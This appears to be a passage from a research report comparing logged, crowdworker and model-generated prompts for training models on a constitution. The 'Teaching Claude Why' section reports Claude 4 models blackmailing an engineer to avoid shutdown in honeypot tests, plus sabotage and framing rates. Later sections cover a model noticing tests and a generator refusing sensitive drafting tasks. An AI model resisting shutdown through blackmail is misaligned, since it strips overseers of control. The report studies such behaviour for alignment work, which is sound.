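Crowdworker prompts tend to be short. Zheng and colleagues report an average of 18.9 tokens (pieces of words) per prompt in Anthropic's data and 36.9 in OpenAssistant, compared with 69.5 in their own log. Pasted templates and code probably account for part of the gap. Still, 19 tokens is only about 14 English words, which is enough to ask whether to report a colleague for theft but not to explain that the colleague is a friend with a sick child.

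The conversations are also short, averaging 3.4 turns in PRISM and running two to four in Community Alignment. Most red-team conversations lasted one to four turns. Nobody comes to depend on a chatbot in so few exchanges, so training a model to handle dependence requires logged or deliberately constructed conversations.

Workers also have no real stake in the answer, and the effect of this is harder to measure. A worker who invents a dying parent can end the task and move on, whereas a real user may come back the next day, angry or ashamed. None of the four collections tests whether this changes how people write, but a worker who doesn't need the answer has less reason to add awkward details or to object when the advice is wrong for them.

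Some tasks may also upset the people who do them. Anthropic warned its red-team workers about the content, let them avoid topics they found distressing and suggested breaks. Ganguli and colleagues say workers enjoyed the task and reported few negative emotions. But their detailed figures come from 15 people who reviewed finished conversations, not from the workers who wrote them. These reviewers rated how upset they felt at 0.31 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. They were paid by the hour and had daily contact with the researchers, and anyone who disliked the work could have left before answering.

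Crowdworkers should be able to avoid distressing subjects, but a collection will probably then have fewer prompts about suicide or abuse. Specialists with proper support could fill that gap better than a general pool of workers pressured to cover every subject.

### Workers who use AI to write

Crowdworkers may use a language model to write their prompts. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave Mechanical Turk workers a summarising task and recorded their keystrokes. Using these records and a classifier for AI-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model.

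*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimates that around 30 percent of crowdworkers used AI on a summarization task when they had no instructions about it. Asking them not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The AI-written summaries were good but resembled one another. Workers asked not to use AI included fewer of the essential keywords.

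Neither study shows how often crowdworkers now use models to write values prompts. The rate could be higher than in the studies because far more people use AI now than in 2023, or lower because a model saves less effort on a one-line question than on a summary. Asking for a long, detailed dilemma fixes the problem of short prompts but gives workers more reason to use a model. If they do, the developer would pay human rates for model-generated prompts and record them as crowdworker-written.

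OpenAssistant banned volunteers who posted text from ChatGPT, and it searched for phrases such as "as a large language model". This search catches copied answers, but a copied prompt would rarely contain such a phrase.

### A brief for commissioning values prompts

Recruitment should start from the principles. For each one, the developer can list the people it is meant to protect and those whose requests would affect them. Both landlords and tenants should write prompts for a principle about fairness in housing, and disabled people should write them for one about accommodating disabled users. The developer can then fill the remaining places using quotas for age, education, country and language. Some people don't do paid online tasks, so the developer may have to reach them through libraries, unions or religious organisations.

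If members of the public wrote the constitution, they should also write some of the prompts. PRISM's survey asked participants to describe in their own words how an AI should behave. A developer could ask the same question, then ask participants to write a message where that behaviour would matter. Doing this in the 2023 public-constitution experiment would have produced at least some prompts relevant to the public's principles.

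The instruction itself could read:

> Think of a time when you or someone you know couldn't tell what was right, or couldn't do right by everyone. Write the message you might have sent to a chatbot that day. You can ask for advice, a letter, a plan or information. Include the details that made the situation difficult, but change names, places and anything else that could identify someone. Write the way you normally write. You can also make up a situation or skip this task, and we will pay you the same.

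This wording leaves out example subjects because PRISM's examples may have steered people. It mentions letters and plans because many values questions come up in practical requests. In a second step, the developer can show the writer a model's reply and ask for an honest response, which would produce the pushback that opening messages lack. Before ordering the full set, the developer can randomly assign 50 people to each of two versions of the instruction and compare which principles their prompts raise.

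A cap of ten prompts per person, with no more than two on the same subject, would prevent the concentration seen in Anthropic's data. A set of 5,000 prompts would then need at least 500 writers. Hourly pay is better than pay per prompt because it removes the incentive to write prompts from templates.

To check authenticity, the developer can ask workers not to use AI, disable pasting and, with their knowledge, record how they type. None of these checks should lead to automatic rejection. Dictation or assistive software may look like pasting, so automatic rejection would remove some of the disabled writers the developer set out to recruit. It is fairer to ask a short follow-up question about the situation and have a person check a random sample for templates and near-copies. If a worker admits to using AI, the developer can pay them anyway and file the prompt as model-generated.

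## Generating prompts with a model

A language model can write almost any number of prompts about any principle in a constitution for very little money. Because the prompts don't come from real requests, the developer needs nobody's consent and exposes no user. But the prompts also represent no real user, even when the model writes, for example, a tenant's question about an eviction notice.

The prompts a model generates depend on how the developer instructs it. The developer can show it examples to imitate, name a trait that the prompts should bring up, or have it invent situations based on sections of a constitution and then revise its drafts.

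### Imitating examples

For the first constitutional training, Bai and colleagues had a pretrained model (one that has only learned to predict text) write more red-team prompts by imitating a few examples.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) did the same with ordinary requests. It used 175 instructions that people had written for an earlier project as examples for OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The model produced 52,000 different instructions, with answers, for less than $500, or under one cent each. By comparison, a conversation at PRISM's rates costs about £1.75 in wages.

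Taori and colleagues trained a small open model on these instructions and answers. Five of them then compared it blind with text-davinci-003, and it won 90 comparisons to 89. The test requests covered areas such as email, social media and productivity tools, so the near-tie is evidence about everyday instructions rather than moral questions.

When a model writes prompts by imitating examples, it adds new prompts more easily than new subjects. If none of the examples involves a disabled user, the model is unlikely to write about one. It may also copy flaws in the examples. Some of Anthropic's red-team workers reused a template for insults, and a model given several of those attacks will probably write more of them.

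Models trained on conversations, rather than shown a few examples, also reproduce traits of those conversations. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) trained models on different datasets to play the user, then gave them the same goals and the same assistant. A classifier trained only on the original conversations identified which of two datasets a model had been trained on with 59 to 75 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A generator trained on WildChat will therefore probably write somewhat like WildChat's unusual users. It may also repeat their private details, so generated prompts are guaranteed to expose nobody only if no private logs go into the generator.

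### Starting from a trait

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes a version of constitutional training that the company first used for Claude 3. Researchers listed traits they wanted, such as telling people the truth even when they would rather hear something else. Claude wrote messages relevant to each trait, including questions about values and about Claude itself. It then read the traits, wrote several answers to each message and ranked the answers by how well they fitted its character. Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings.

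Generating prompts with a model brings *raise*, the share of prompts that bring up the principle, close to one in the formula for a principle's training signal. A model can write a thousand prompts that bring up a principle found in only one of every thousand logged messages.

A relevant prompt can still be too easy. Almost any model will give a good answer to "Do you just tell people what they want to hear?", which is openly about honesty. A user who shares a weak poem the night before reading it at a funeral tests honesty much harder, without mentioning it. Anthropic didn't report how many of Claude's messages were direct questions like the first and how many were situations like the second. It did say that researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour, so the method needs human work even though Claude writes all the text.

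### Drafting scenarios from a constitution

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer process that Anthropic developed to fix a problem seen in fictional test scenarios, where Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Such tests are called honeypots because they offer the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

The researchers built a dataset called "difficult advice", in which the user has the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks Claude for help. The process has six steps:

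1. Divide the constitution into smaller sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are moderately high, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt, with guidance on what makes a good one.
5. Generate an answer under temporary instructions that encourage responses in line with the constitution.
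6. Have Claude read the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

The researchers also told the model they were worried about a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for principles relevant to that behaviour.

In the one published example, chosen at random, the user claims to be the cybersecurity architect for a power grid. Staff must approve any defensive measure that might affect more than 10 percent of the network, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the approval delay, and the user asks whether to raise the threshold to 20 or 25 percent. Claude declines to pick a number. It asks what caused the earlier failure and suggests letting small, reversible measures run automatically while people still approve the risky ones.

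Kutasov and colleagues compared this method with training on honeypots modelled on the test. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, keeping answers that resist the temptation | About 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with answers written under instructions about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
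| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data matched the largest honeypot set with one twenty-eighth of the text. It also led to the least misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment. The broader result matters more because a model can learn to pass a particular test without improving elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

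### How much the prompts mattered

Kutasov and colleagues also left out individual steps to see which ones were necessary. The misalignment rate was 2 percent without the prompt rewrite in step 4, which is within the margin of error of the full process's rate. It rose to 19 percent without the answer rewrite in step 6, almost as high as with no added training.

This suggests that a developer with limited time should spend it on the answers. It doesn't show that the source of the prompts is unimportant, because leaving out step 4 removed only the editing. The prompts were still Claude's drafts of scenarios based on the same constitution.

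The advice data and the honeypots differed in their answers as well as their prompts. The researchers describe a final rewrite for the advice answers but only temporary instructions for the honeypot answers. Without the rewrite, the advice data did much worse than the honeypots that used those instructions (19 percent against 3), although the advice set was also much smaller. Better answers may therefore explain much of the advice data's efficiency.

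None of the datasets in these experiments used prompts from real users. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, by contrast, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) took 300,000 prompts, 90 percent of them from real user conversations in WildChat, and had a model write new answers guided by a constitution. The researchers had already pretrained their models on text that included comments based on that constitution. The benefits of those comments shrank when they trained the models on the same prompts with the original answers instead.

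Logged prompts can therefore help teach a constitution if the answers reflect it. But neither study compares logged and generated prompts with equally good answers. A fair test would run logged and generated dilemmas about the same principle through steps 5 and 6, then train one model on each set.

The finding about answers also comes from training in which the model imitates them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so there is no prewritten answer to improve. Kutasov and colleagues say that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning when the rewards were well aligned, but they don't report results without the prompt rewrite.

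Two other experiments suggest that the choice of prompts does matter. In one, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) to simple harmful requests, leaving the user's words unchanged. The model improved slightly faster on the honeypot tests even though the tools were of no use for the requests, so variety in the surrounding material seems to help.

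The other experiment tested whether a developer can explain a principle in documents instead of finding prompts for it. Anthropic also trains on documents about its constitution, and training on such documents before chat training is called alignment midtraining. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a charter with seven rules for choosing trading ships. Their documents covered all seven rules, but the examples in later training required only five.

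The models learned those five rules fully. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. The improvement was smaller still when the documents only described those two rules without demonstrating them. A principle without prompts may therefore have some effect if the developer explains it well, but a much weaker effect than one with prompts.

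Baines and colleagues also trained a model on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. They then replaced 164 of the examples with ones where the two conflicted and the answer favoured profit, and the figure fell to 13 percent. The task was narrow and fictional, but the result suggests that a few prompts that force a choice between two motives can outweigh thousands in which both lead to the same answer. A generator that writes only easy cases produces mostly prompts where the motives agree.

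### Repeated names, settings and openings

If a developer sends a model the same instruction 10,000 times, the model starts afresh each time and tends to make the same likely choices. Kutasov and colleagues had to ban the names Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily from the documents they generated. They also noticed that many system prompts began with "You are" and that user messages often opened with "Hi there" or an introduction by name.

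Their main remedy is to generate items in stages. Claude lists broad categories, divides each into subcategories, and then writes several items for each subcategory. It can write those items in a single session, where it can see its earlier items and avoid repeating them.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, adapted the difficult-advice process to train small add-ons that make other models safer. They had Claude Opus 5 extract 40 principles, think of ten types of situation for each and write ten scenarios per type, or 4,000 in total. They also gave it the earlier advice about varied openings, but 33.6 percent of the system prompts still began with the label "Deployment context:", which a phrase in their template had suggested. Rewording the template cut the label to under 1 percent of the prompts.

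After filtering, 1,960 advice conversations remained, with no near-duplicates. When the researchers sorted them into 50 groups by vocabulary, the largest group held 5.1 percent of the conversations. These checks compare wording, but prompts with different wording can present similar dilemmas. For example, a nurse who wants to skip a second signature and an engineer who wants to skip an inspection raise nearly the same question about oversight. A developer therefore also has to count how many different conflicts the prompts contain.

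*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that a uniform sample of users from WildChat, a log of real conversations, was not necessarily more diverse than recent synthetic datasets, partly because many of those users only talk about coding. But WildChat was large enough for the researchers to select a more diverse subset.

### Dilemmas that explain themselves

Generated dilemmas often have the moral problem already spelled out, partly because of the instructions given to the model. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, uses a template with instructions to raise the stakes, add conflicting loyalties and time pressure, and make the decision very hard. The dilemma must be three paragraphs long and end with a question that offers two choices.

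*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses a subtler template. It instructs the model to leave the conflicting interests implicit and, in most cases, not to explain which principles conflict. It also requires a two-way choice at the end, and generic names and places that avoid specific cultural references. The rule against specific cultural references would probably remove the father's faith from the example of the family arguing about a blood transfusion, although his faith is the reason for the argument.

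Both templates produce test questions, which are easier to score when they present a clear choice. In training, a clear choice removes part of the task. Someone who asks for help with a message telling her sister she won't be at the wedding hasn't listed the considerations on each side. The model has to identify that honesty and kindness might conflict, and it may find a third option. A prompt that ends "Should I tell the truth or protect her feelings?" already states the conflict and offers only two options.

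The power-grid prompt has some of the same tidiness, even though it comes from a process designed to make prompts more realistic. It contains the rule's history and the argument for changing it, followed by a request for a threshold that balances a fast response against the risk of an outage.

### Messages that people wouldn't type

The power-grid message is also long, at about 230 words. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) examined about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which people worked on one task over several turns. Users typed an average of 150 words in the entire conversation.

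Liu and colleagues summarised the task in each conversation and had models play a user with the same task. Some models had a generic persona, "a human user", and others had one that fitted the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. One simulator, UserLM, was trained on WildChat.

| Who wrote the user's messages | Words per conversation | Vocabulary diversity score | Error rate from a grammar checker |
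|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 59 | 9.2 |
| UserLM | 90 | 21 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 418 | 112 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 153 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2, persona that fits the task | 2,102 | 129 | 6.5 |

A more detailed persona made GPT-5.2 write three times as much. UserLM came closest to real users in length, but its vocabulary was much narrower. The simulated users also tended to reveal more about themselves, express more joy and give much more positive feedback than real users. Conversations like these are a poor source of prompts for training a model to stay honest when a user pushes back.

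Real requests can be even shorter in a search box. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 queries from a Danish search system with synthetic ones. Only 21 percent of the real queries were well-formed sentences, and 8.8 percent were a single word. Queries written by GPT-5.2 averaged 21.5 words, compared with seven for the real ones, and none was a single word. People probably write more to a chatbot than to a search engine, but training on a principle about asking for clarification requires the vague, two-word messages that a generator rarely writes.

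One cause is that developers train these models to be assistants, so they write like assistants even when they play the user. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this tendency in a model's internal activity. They had the model reflect on the same conversations from the user's side and from the assistant's side, and computed the average difference in activity between the two. Adding that difference to the model's activity while it wrote requests made the requests shorter and more casual. Their average score for resembling a real user's requests rose from 1.5 to 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5.

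For example, the unmodified model asked for help with flat-pack furniture by listing the stages of the job, including reviewing the manual. The modified model just asked for someone to guide it through the process. In longer conversations, however, the technique exaggerated the behaviour that the researchers had asked the simulated user to show, and it may hide differences between individual users. It also requires access to the model's internals.

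People sometimes find generated scenarios realistic. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a human reviewed every scenario before it entered a test of model behaviour, and 100 recruited participants then rated the scenarios 4.10 out of 5 for overall realism. This is good evidence that human review helps. But the participants judged scenarios individually, so their ratings don't measure whether the set as a whole resembles logged conversations. If 1,000 messages were all long, polite and well organised, each could pass as real, but the set would look nothing like a log.

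A developer can fix some of this in the instructions. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite prompts after telling it that people usually give less context and organise it badly. In their experiment, the rewriting made no measurable difference to misalignment. They didn't test principles about clarification or plain language, for which realistic wording could matter more.

### Cases the generator leaves out

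Some prompts never get written because the generator refuses. In Lowet and Kurzeja's work, Claude Opus 5 refused to draft about 10 percent of the prompts based on the constitution and 3 percent of a control set about everyday matters such as gardening and travel. The gap suggests that refusals are concentrated in sensitive subjects, which a constitution often covers in the most detail.

Refusals aren't visible in the finished set, so the developer has to record them by principle and fill the gaps another way. When Opus 5 occasionally refused to write a fictional story for the same project, Lowet and Kurzeja gave the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Bai and colleagues used a pretrained model with no training in refusing, which probably made it easier to generate red-team prompts in bulk.

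Instructions can also narrow the set of prompts without anyone noticing. Lowet and Kurzeja kept the sentence about extreme action from the original process. As a result, the principles that Opus 5 extracted from the constitution's 39 sections were mostly about oversight, honesty and self-interest, which suited a project about misaligned AI. A developer who wants prompts for the whole constitution should write a separate instruction for each section, or the sections on other subjects may get almost none.

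Even with a neutral instruction, the generator's values affect which cases it produces. Opus 5 chose the principles, invented the situations, wrote the prompts and scored the results for realism and for agreement with the constitution. A real situation that it treats as implausible can drop out at any of these stages. Wingate and colleagues found that, when answering everyday ethical questions, models mention religion less often than people expect. The same models might also write prompts about grief in which nobody has a faith, although the study didn't test this. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* used three models from two companies to reduce such bias, but those models may share the same blind spots.

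When a developer tells the model to write as a particular kind of user, such as a 70-year-old woman in Lagos, the result is the model's idea of what she would ask. The number of such prompts doesn't show how many people share her concern, since the developer chose that number. The people a principle protects can supply or correct the scenarios, and a developer can also start from values that appear in real traffic.

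### Prompts that look like tests

A model may also notice that a prompt is artificial. According to Fortune (2025), in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested, especially when the scenario was strange. In one case it told the supposed user, "I think you're testing me", and asked them to be honest about what was happening.

A model that learns the constitution only from artificial prompts might connect good behaviour with artificial situations and act differently with real users. Test results are misleading for a similar reason if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. The evidence on recognition comes from tests, so it is unknown how often training on artificial prompts has this effect.

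Most attempts to reduce the problem involve Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in generated conversations. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make its scenarios more realistic. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports tests in which a judge was shown a Petri conversation and a real one and asked which was real. In tests for reward hacking, where a model games its scoring, the judge picked the Petri conversation 4.6 percent of the time. Giving Petri resources from real deployments raised the rate to 32.8 percent.

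*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that making individual prompts more realistic didn't make whole conversations harder to distinguish from real ones. The harmful scenarios and the unnatural way the conversations unfolded seemed to reveal that they were artificial. This is a reason to include ordinary requests in a training set, where a principle matters only a little, and to place some dilemmas late in a conversation about something else.

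## Comparing which principles each source exercises

Most studies of logged, crowdworker and model-generated prompts examine a single source and use their own categories, so their figures are hard to compare. A few apply one measure to several datasets, such as the values the conversations involve, the rate of harmful content or how predictable the wording is. None of these studies measures how often a given principle applies, but their combined results allow a rough estimate.

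### The Value Imprint audit

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) published the first audit of the human values in datasets used for training on human feedback. To decide what counts as a value, they searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, and kept 120 of 2,361 articles. They identified each article's main value and grouped these values into seven categories: information seeking (facts for immediate use), knowledge (understanding for its own sake), duty, civility, empathy, well-being, and rights and justice.

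Five researchers then labelled 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's helpfulness and red-team data. Crowdworkers wrote the prompts, and the conversations included the chatbot's replies. The researchers assigned each conversation exactly one value. They labelled "I want to rob my dentist when he comes out of work" as duty, and a message from someone who saw nothing wrong with hitting their own dog as rights and justice. In a trial on 200 conversations, the annotators' agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

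The team trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three full datasets: HH-RLHF; WebGPT, a set of questions for a model that looks up its answers online; and the model-generated Alpaca instructions with new answers from GPT-4.

| Value (percent of items) | HH-RLHF, preferred replies | WebGPT | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 33.84 | 78.17 | 66.56 |
| Information seeking | 31.71 | 5.67 | 26.45 |
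| Rights and justice | 1.76 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| The other four values together | 32.69 | 16.12 | 6.82 |

Knowledge and information seeking dominate all three datasets, and rights and justice are the least common in each. The differences between datasets probably depend more on the instructions for writing the prompts than on who or what wrote them. Anthropic's red-team workers had to provoke harmful replies, and such requests often fall under duty or civility, while Alpaca's generator imitated ordinary tasks.

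The smallest figures are the least reliable. Rights and justice made up 3.1 percent of the items that people labelled, but the classifier found only 1.76 percent in the full dataset. The labelled items were a random sample, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so the classifier probably undercounts this category. In Alpaca, the category's 0.17 percent is about 88 of 52,002 items. If the classifier wrongly put one in 1,000 of the other items in this category, more than half of the 88 would be mistakes. The classifier was trained only on HH-RLHF. A human check of 500 results found 84 percent correct, but Obi and colleagues give no separate figure for Alpaca or WebGPT.

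Labelling prompts and answers together could mislead someone who wants only the prompts, but in HH-RLHF the final reply seems to have made little difference. Each conversation has two versions, one ending in the reply a worker preferred and the other in the reply the worker rejected. Rights and justice made up 1.76 percent of both, and the shares for knowledge differed by 0.13 percentage points. One reason may be that the classifier reads only the first 128 tokens. By Zheng and colleagues' counts, the average conversation has about 225, so the classifier often stops before the final reply.

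The limit of one value per item is a bigger problem. In one item labelled as information seeking, a user asks for the nearest place to get a flu vaccine. The chatbot names a clinic in Binghamton, New York, without knowing where the user is. A principle about honesty applies directly to that answer, but the audit has no category for honesty and doesn't allow a second label.

The audit also includes no chatbot logs. Huang and colleagues found that practical and knowledge-related values dominate Claude's conversations too, so logs probably have a similar imbalance, but their categories differ from the audit's. Researchers still use the audit's labels for HH-RLHF, for example in *Labels have Human Values* (2026), so errors in those labels may affect later work.

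### Newer audits

A more recent audit does include logged prompts. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied why models agree with users too readily. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, the model-comparison site that supplied part of LMSYS-Chat-1M. They used a model to identify the conversations in which the user makes a claim and to label each one with every subject that applied.

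| Subject (percent of conversations with a claim) | Chatbot Arena, logged | HH-RLHF, crowdworkers | Community Alignment, crowdworkers asked about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 86.4 | 91.7 | 59.4 |
| Morals and relationships | 18.1 | 12.6 | 30.2 |
| The user's view of themselves | 9.8 | 13.3 | 37.0 |
| The nature of AI | 8.9 | 6.2 | 2.8 |

On morals and relationships, the logged prompts fall between the two crowdworker datasets. This fits PRISM's evidence that the topics in a crowdworker dataset depend heavily on the instructions the workers receive.

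These percentages exclude conversations without a claim, which probably exaggerates the differences. If each sample contained the full 50,000 examples, moral claims appeared in about 4.6 percent of the Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF samples and 6.6 percent of the Community Alignment sample. The method also misses requests that raise a moral question without making a claim, such as one for help with a eulogy for a cruel father.

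The audit also offers some evidence about honesty. Chatbot Arena has more false claims than HH-RLHF and substantially more users who seem hostile to disagreement. Some of these users were probably testing the models, but their messages are still useful for training on a principle about honesty, because the honest answer isn't the one the user wants.

The researchers also had a generator write 3,298 prompts that invite undue agreement, for use in testing models. They crossed five subjects with seven kinds of pressure, two levels of stakes and three levels of openness to disagreement. Each of the 210 combinations has 14 to 16 prompts, and no log would be this balanced. But when two other models checked one prompt from each combination, both found the intended kind of pressure in only 76 percent of them. All 30 prompts meant to contain flattery did, but only six of the 30 meant to contain hostility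 did. A developer who counted prompts by the generator's instructions would greatly overestimate the number of hostile users.

Another comparison suggests why a constitution and a prompt set may not match. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted keywords in annotators' reasons for preferring one answer to another in HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, and in PRISM's survey answers about how AI should behave in general. Words about fairness appeared in 0.7 percent of the reasons and 11.5 percent of the survey answers, and words about safety in 2.5 and 10.7 percent. These are different kinds of text, so the gap is only suggestive. But writing a constitution is much closer to answering the survey than to explaining a preference, and the people who write one may care about matters that rarely come up in individual conversations.

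### Flagged content across datasets

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on the user turns of six datasets.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | User turns flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Experts | 0.00% |
| Alpaca | A model | 0.01% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who shared their conversations | 0.16% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 0.53% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (1,000 examples) | Visitors to a model-comparison site | 3.08% |
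| WildChat | Anonymous users of a free chatbot | 6.05% |

WildChat's rate of flagged content is 38 times ShareGPT's, though both contain logged conversations. Alpaca's model-generated prompts have almost no flagged content, but a model also wrote most of the red-team prompts for the first constitutional training. A developer therefore can't predict how much harmful material a dataset contains just from knowing whether its prompts were logged or generated.

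The overall rate also doesn't show which principles about harm the prompts would exercise. In a separate breakdown by category, sexual content accounts for 5.93 percent of turns in WildChat and 0.02 percent in OpenAssistant. The rates for self-harm are nearly the same, at 0.05 and 0.04 percent. WildChat is still the better place to look for users in crisis, but only because it is larger. The rates imply about 1,300 self-harm turns in WildChat and about 43 in OpenAssistant.

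All these figures depend on the detection tool. In WildChat, OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05 percent of user turns and Detoxify, another classifier, flagged 8.12 percent, but only 3.73 percent were flagged by both. Manual checks showed that most of the turns flagged by just one tool were toxic, so the rates in the table are probably too low.

### Predicting one dataset from another

Zhao and colleagues also tested how well each dataset covers the others. They trained a separate copy of Llama-2 7B, a small open model, on the opening prompts of each dataset and measured how well it predicted the prompts in the rest. They used negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the prompt's actual words. Excluding models trained on the dataset being tested, the WildChat model predicted OpenAssistant and ShareGPT best. It also came close to the best scores on Alpaca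 and Dolly.

This is good evidence that WildChat contains a wide range of ordinary requests, but it is little evidence about rare ones, because the score is an average. If a model scores 2.0 on most prompts but 4.0 on the one prompt in 1,000 in which a disabled user asks for a different kind of answer, the average rises only to 2.002. A dataset could therefore contain no such prompts and still appear to cover the others well.

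The researchers also mapped 10,000 opening prompts from each dataset, placing texts with similar meanings close together. WildChat overlapped almost completely with every other dataset and covered additional areas. Such a map can show that two datasets both contain prompts about immigration, but not whether those prompts exercise the same principles.

### Why covering a topic doesn't cover a principle

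Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) looked for value-laden questions in PRISM for *Value Drifts* and found that many prompts on suitable topics were purely factual. For example, "What is the current immigration rate?" needs an accurate number, while "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" tests whether a model is impartial. A thousand questions like the first would cover immigration thoroughly but barely exercise a principle about impartiality.

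A single principle can also apply across many topics. Respect for a user's autonomy matters when someone refuses medication, leaves a secure job or keeps asking what to text a partner. Software that sorts prompts by subject would put these under health, careers and relationships, so a developer who wants to know how often the principle comes up has to check each prompt against it.

That check covers only one term in the formula for a principle's training signal, because the two answers also have to differ in a way that is relevant to the principle. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured something close to this for traits of style. Structured formatting was relevant in 71 percent of comparisons from public arenas such as Chatbot Arena but only 20 percent of those from PRISM. Friendliness and politeness were more relevant in PRISM. A principle about clear layout would therefore probably get more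 signal from arena prompts, and a principle about tone would probably get more from PRISM prompts.

### Principles by source

The table below combines these results with figures from the individual sources. "Measured" means a study counted something close to the principle, such as flagged messages. "Inferred" means the estimate is based on the subject of the prompts or the instructions used to produce them. "Unknown" means none of these studies gives a usable rate, though others may.

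| Principle family | Logged conversations | Crowdworker prompts | Model-generated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Measured: 0.16% (ShareGPT) to 6.05% (WildChat) of user turns flagged | Measured: 0.53% flagged in OpenAssistant. Inferred: nearly all red-team prompts | Measured: 0.01% flagged in Alpaca. Inferred: nearly all red-team prompts |
| Honesty | Measured in part: more false claims in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF | Measured in part: fewer false claims in HH-RLHF. Inferred: available on request | Inferred: available on request, but with few hostile users |
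| Impartiality on contested issues | Inferred: 3.5% of light users' WildChat conversations concern law or politics | Inferred: common when instructions ask for controversy | Inferred: available on request |
| Autonomy and well-being | Measured: requests for personal advice are 0.9% of WildChat's English first messages and 6% of Claude conversations | Measured: well-being is the main value in 5.9% of hand-labelled HH-RLHF items | Inferred: rare in Alpaca, available on request |
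| Accessibility for disabled people | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Privacy | Inferred: common, since many conversations contain personal details | Measured: 2.4% of Anthropic's red-team attacks sought personal information | Unknown |
| Creative or sexual content | Measured: 62% of English WildChat conversations ask for writing help; 5.9% of all turns are sexual | Measured: 0.02% of OpenAssistant turns are sexual. Creative: unknown | Measured: 0.00% of Alpaca turns are sexual. Creative: unknown |

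Even the measured cells count prompts where a principle could matter, not comparisons where it decides between two answers. They also come from particular datasets, and the rates could be very different with another log or another set of instructions.

The accessibility row is the least certain. A developer could start by searching a log for terms such as "dyslexia" and "screen reader". The search would undercount relevant prompts, because many disabled users ask for plain or short answers without explaining why, but it would find some real prompts to learn from.

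### Whether the source changes the model's values

A difference in prompts matters only if it changes how the trained model behaves. The best-known training results for the public logs measure general ability, so they don't show whether this happens. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on WildChat conversations and scored it on MT-bench, a test of writing, reasoning, coding and similar skills. The model averaged 6.35 out of 10, slightly ahead of Meta's chat version of Llama-2 (6.26) and Vicuna, a model trained on ShareGPT (6.13).

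Zheng and colleagues trained the same base model on two selections from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| Model | Training conversations | MMLU | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | None | 42.4 | 3.95 |
| Upvote | 39,000 that users had voted for, with answers from open models | 45.0 | 5.86 |
| HighQuality | 45,000 with answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models | 47.7 | 6.03 |
| Vicuna 7B | ShareGPT, with over ten times as much text as HighQuality | 49.8 | 6.17 |

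The researchers conclude that the prompts are about as good as ShareGPT's and that Upvote performs worse because of the open models' answers. These results give developers reason to expect that logged prompts with good answers will produce a capable assistant. But a model could gain a point on MT-bench while becoming less honest or less respectful of privacy, and neither test would show it.

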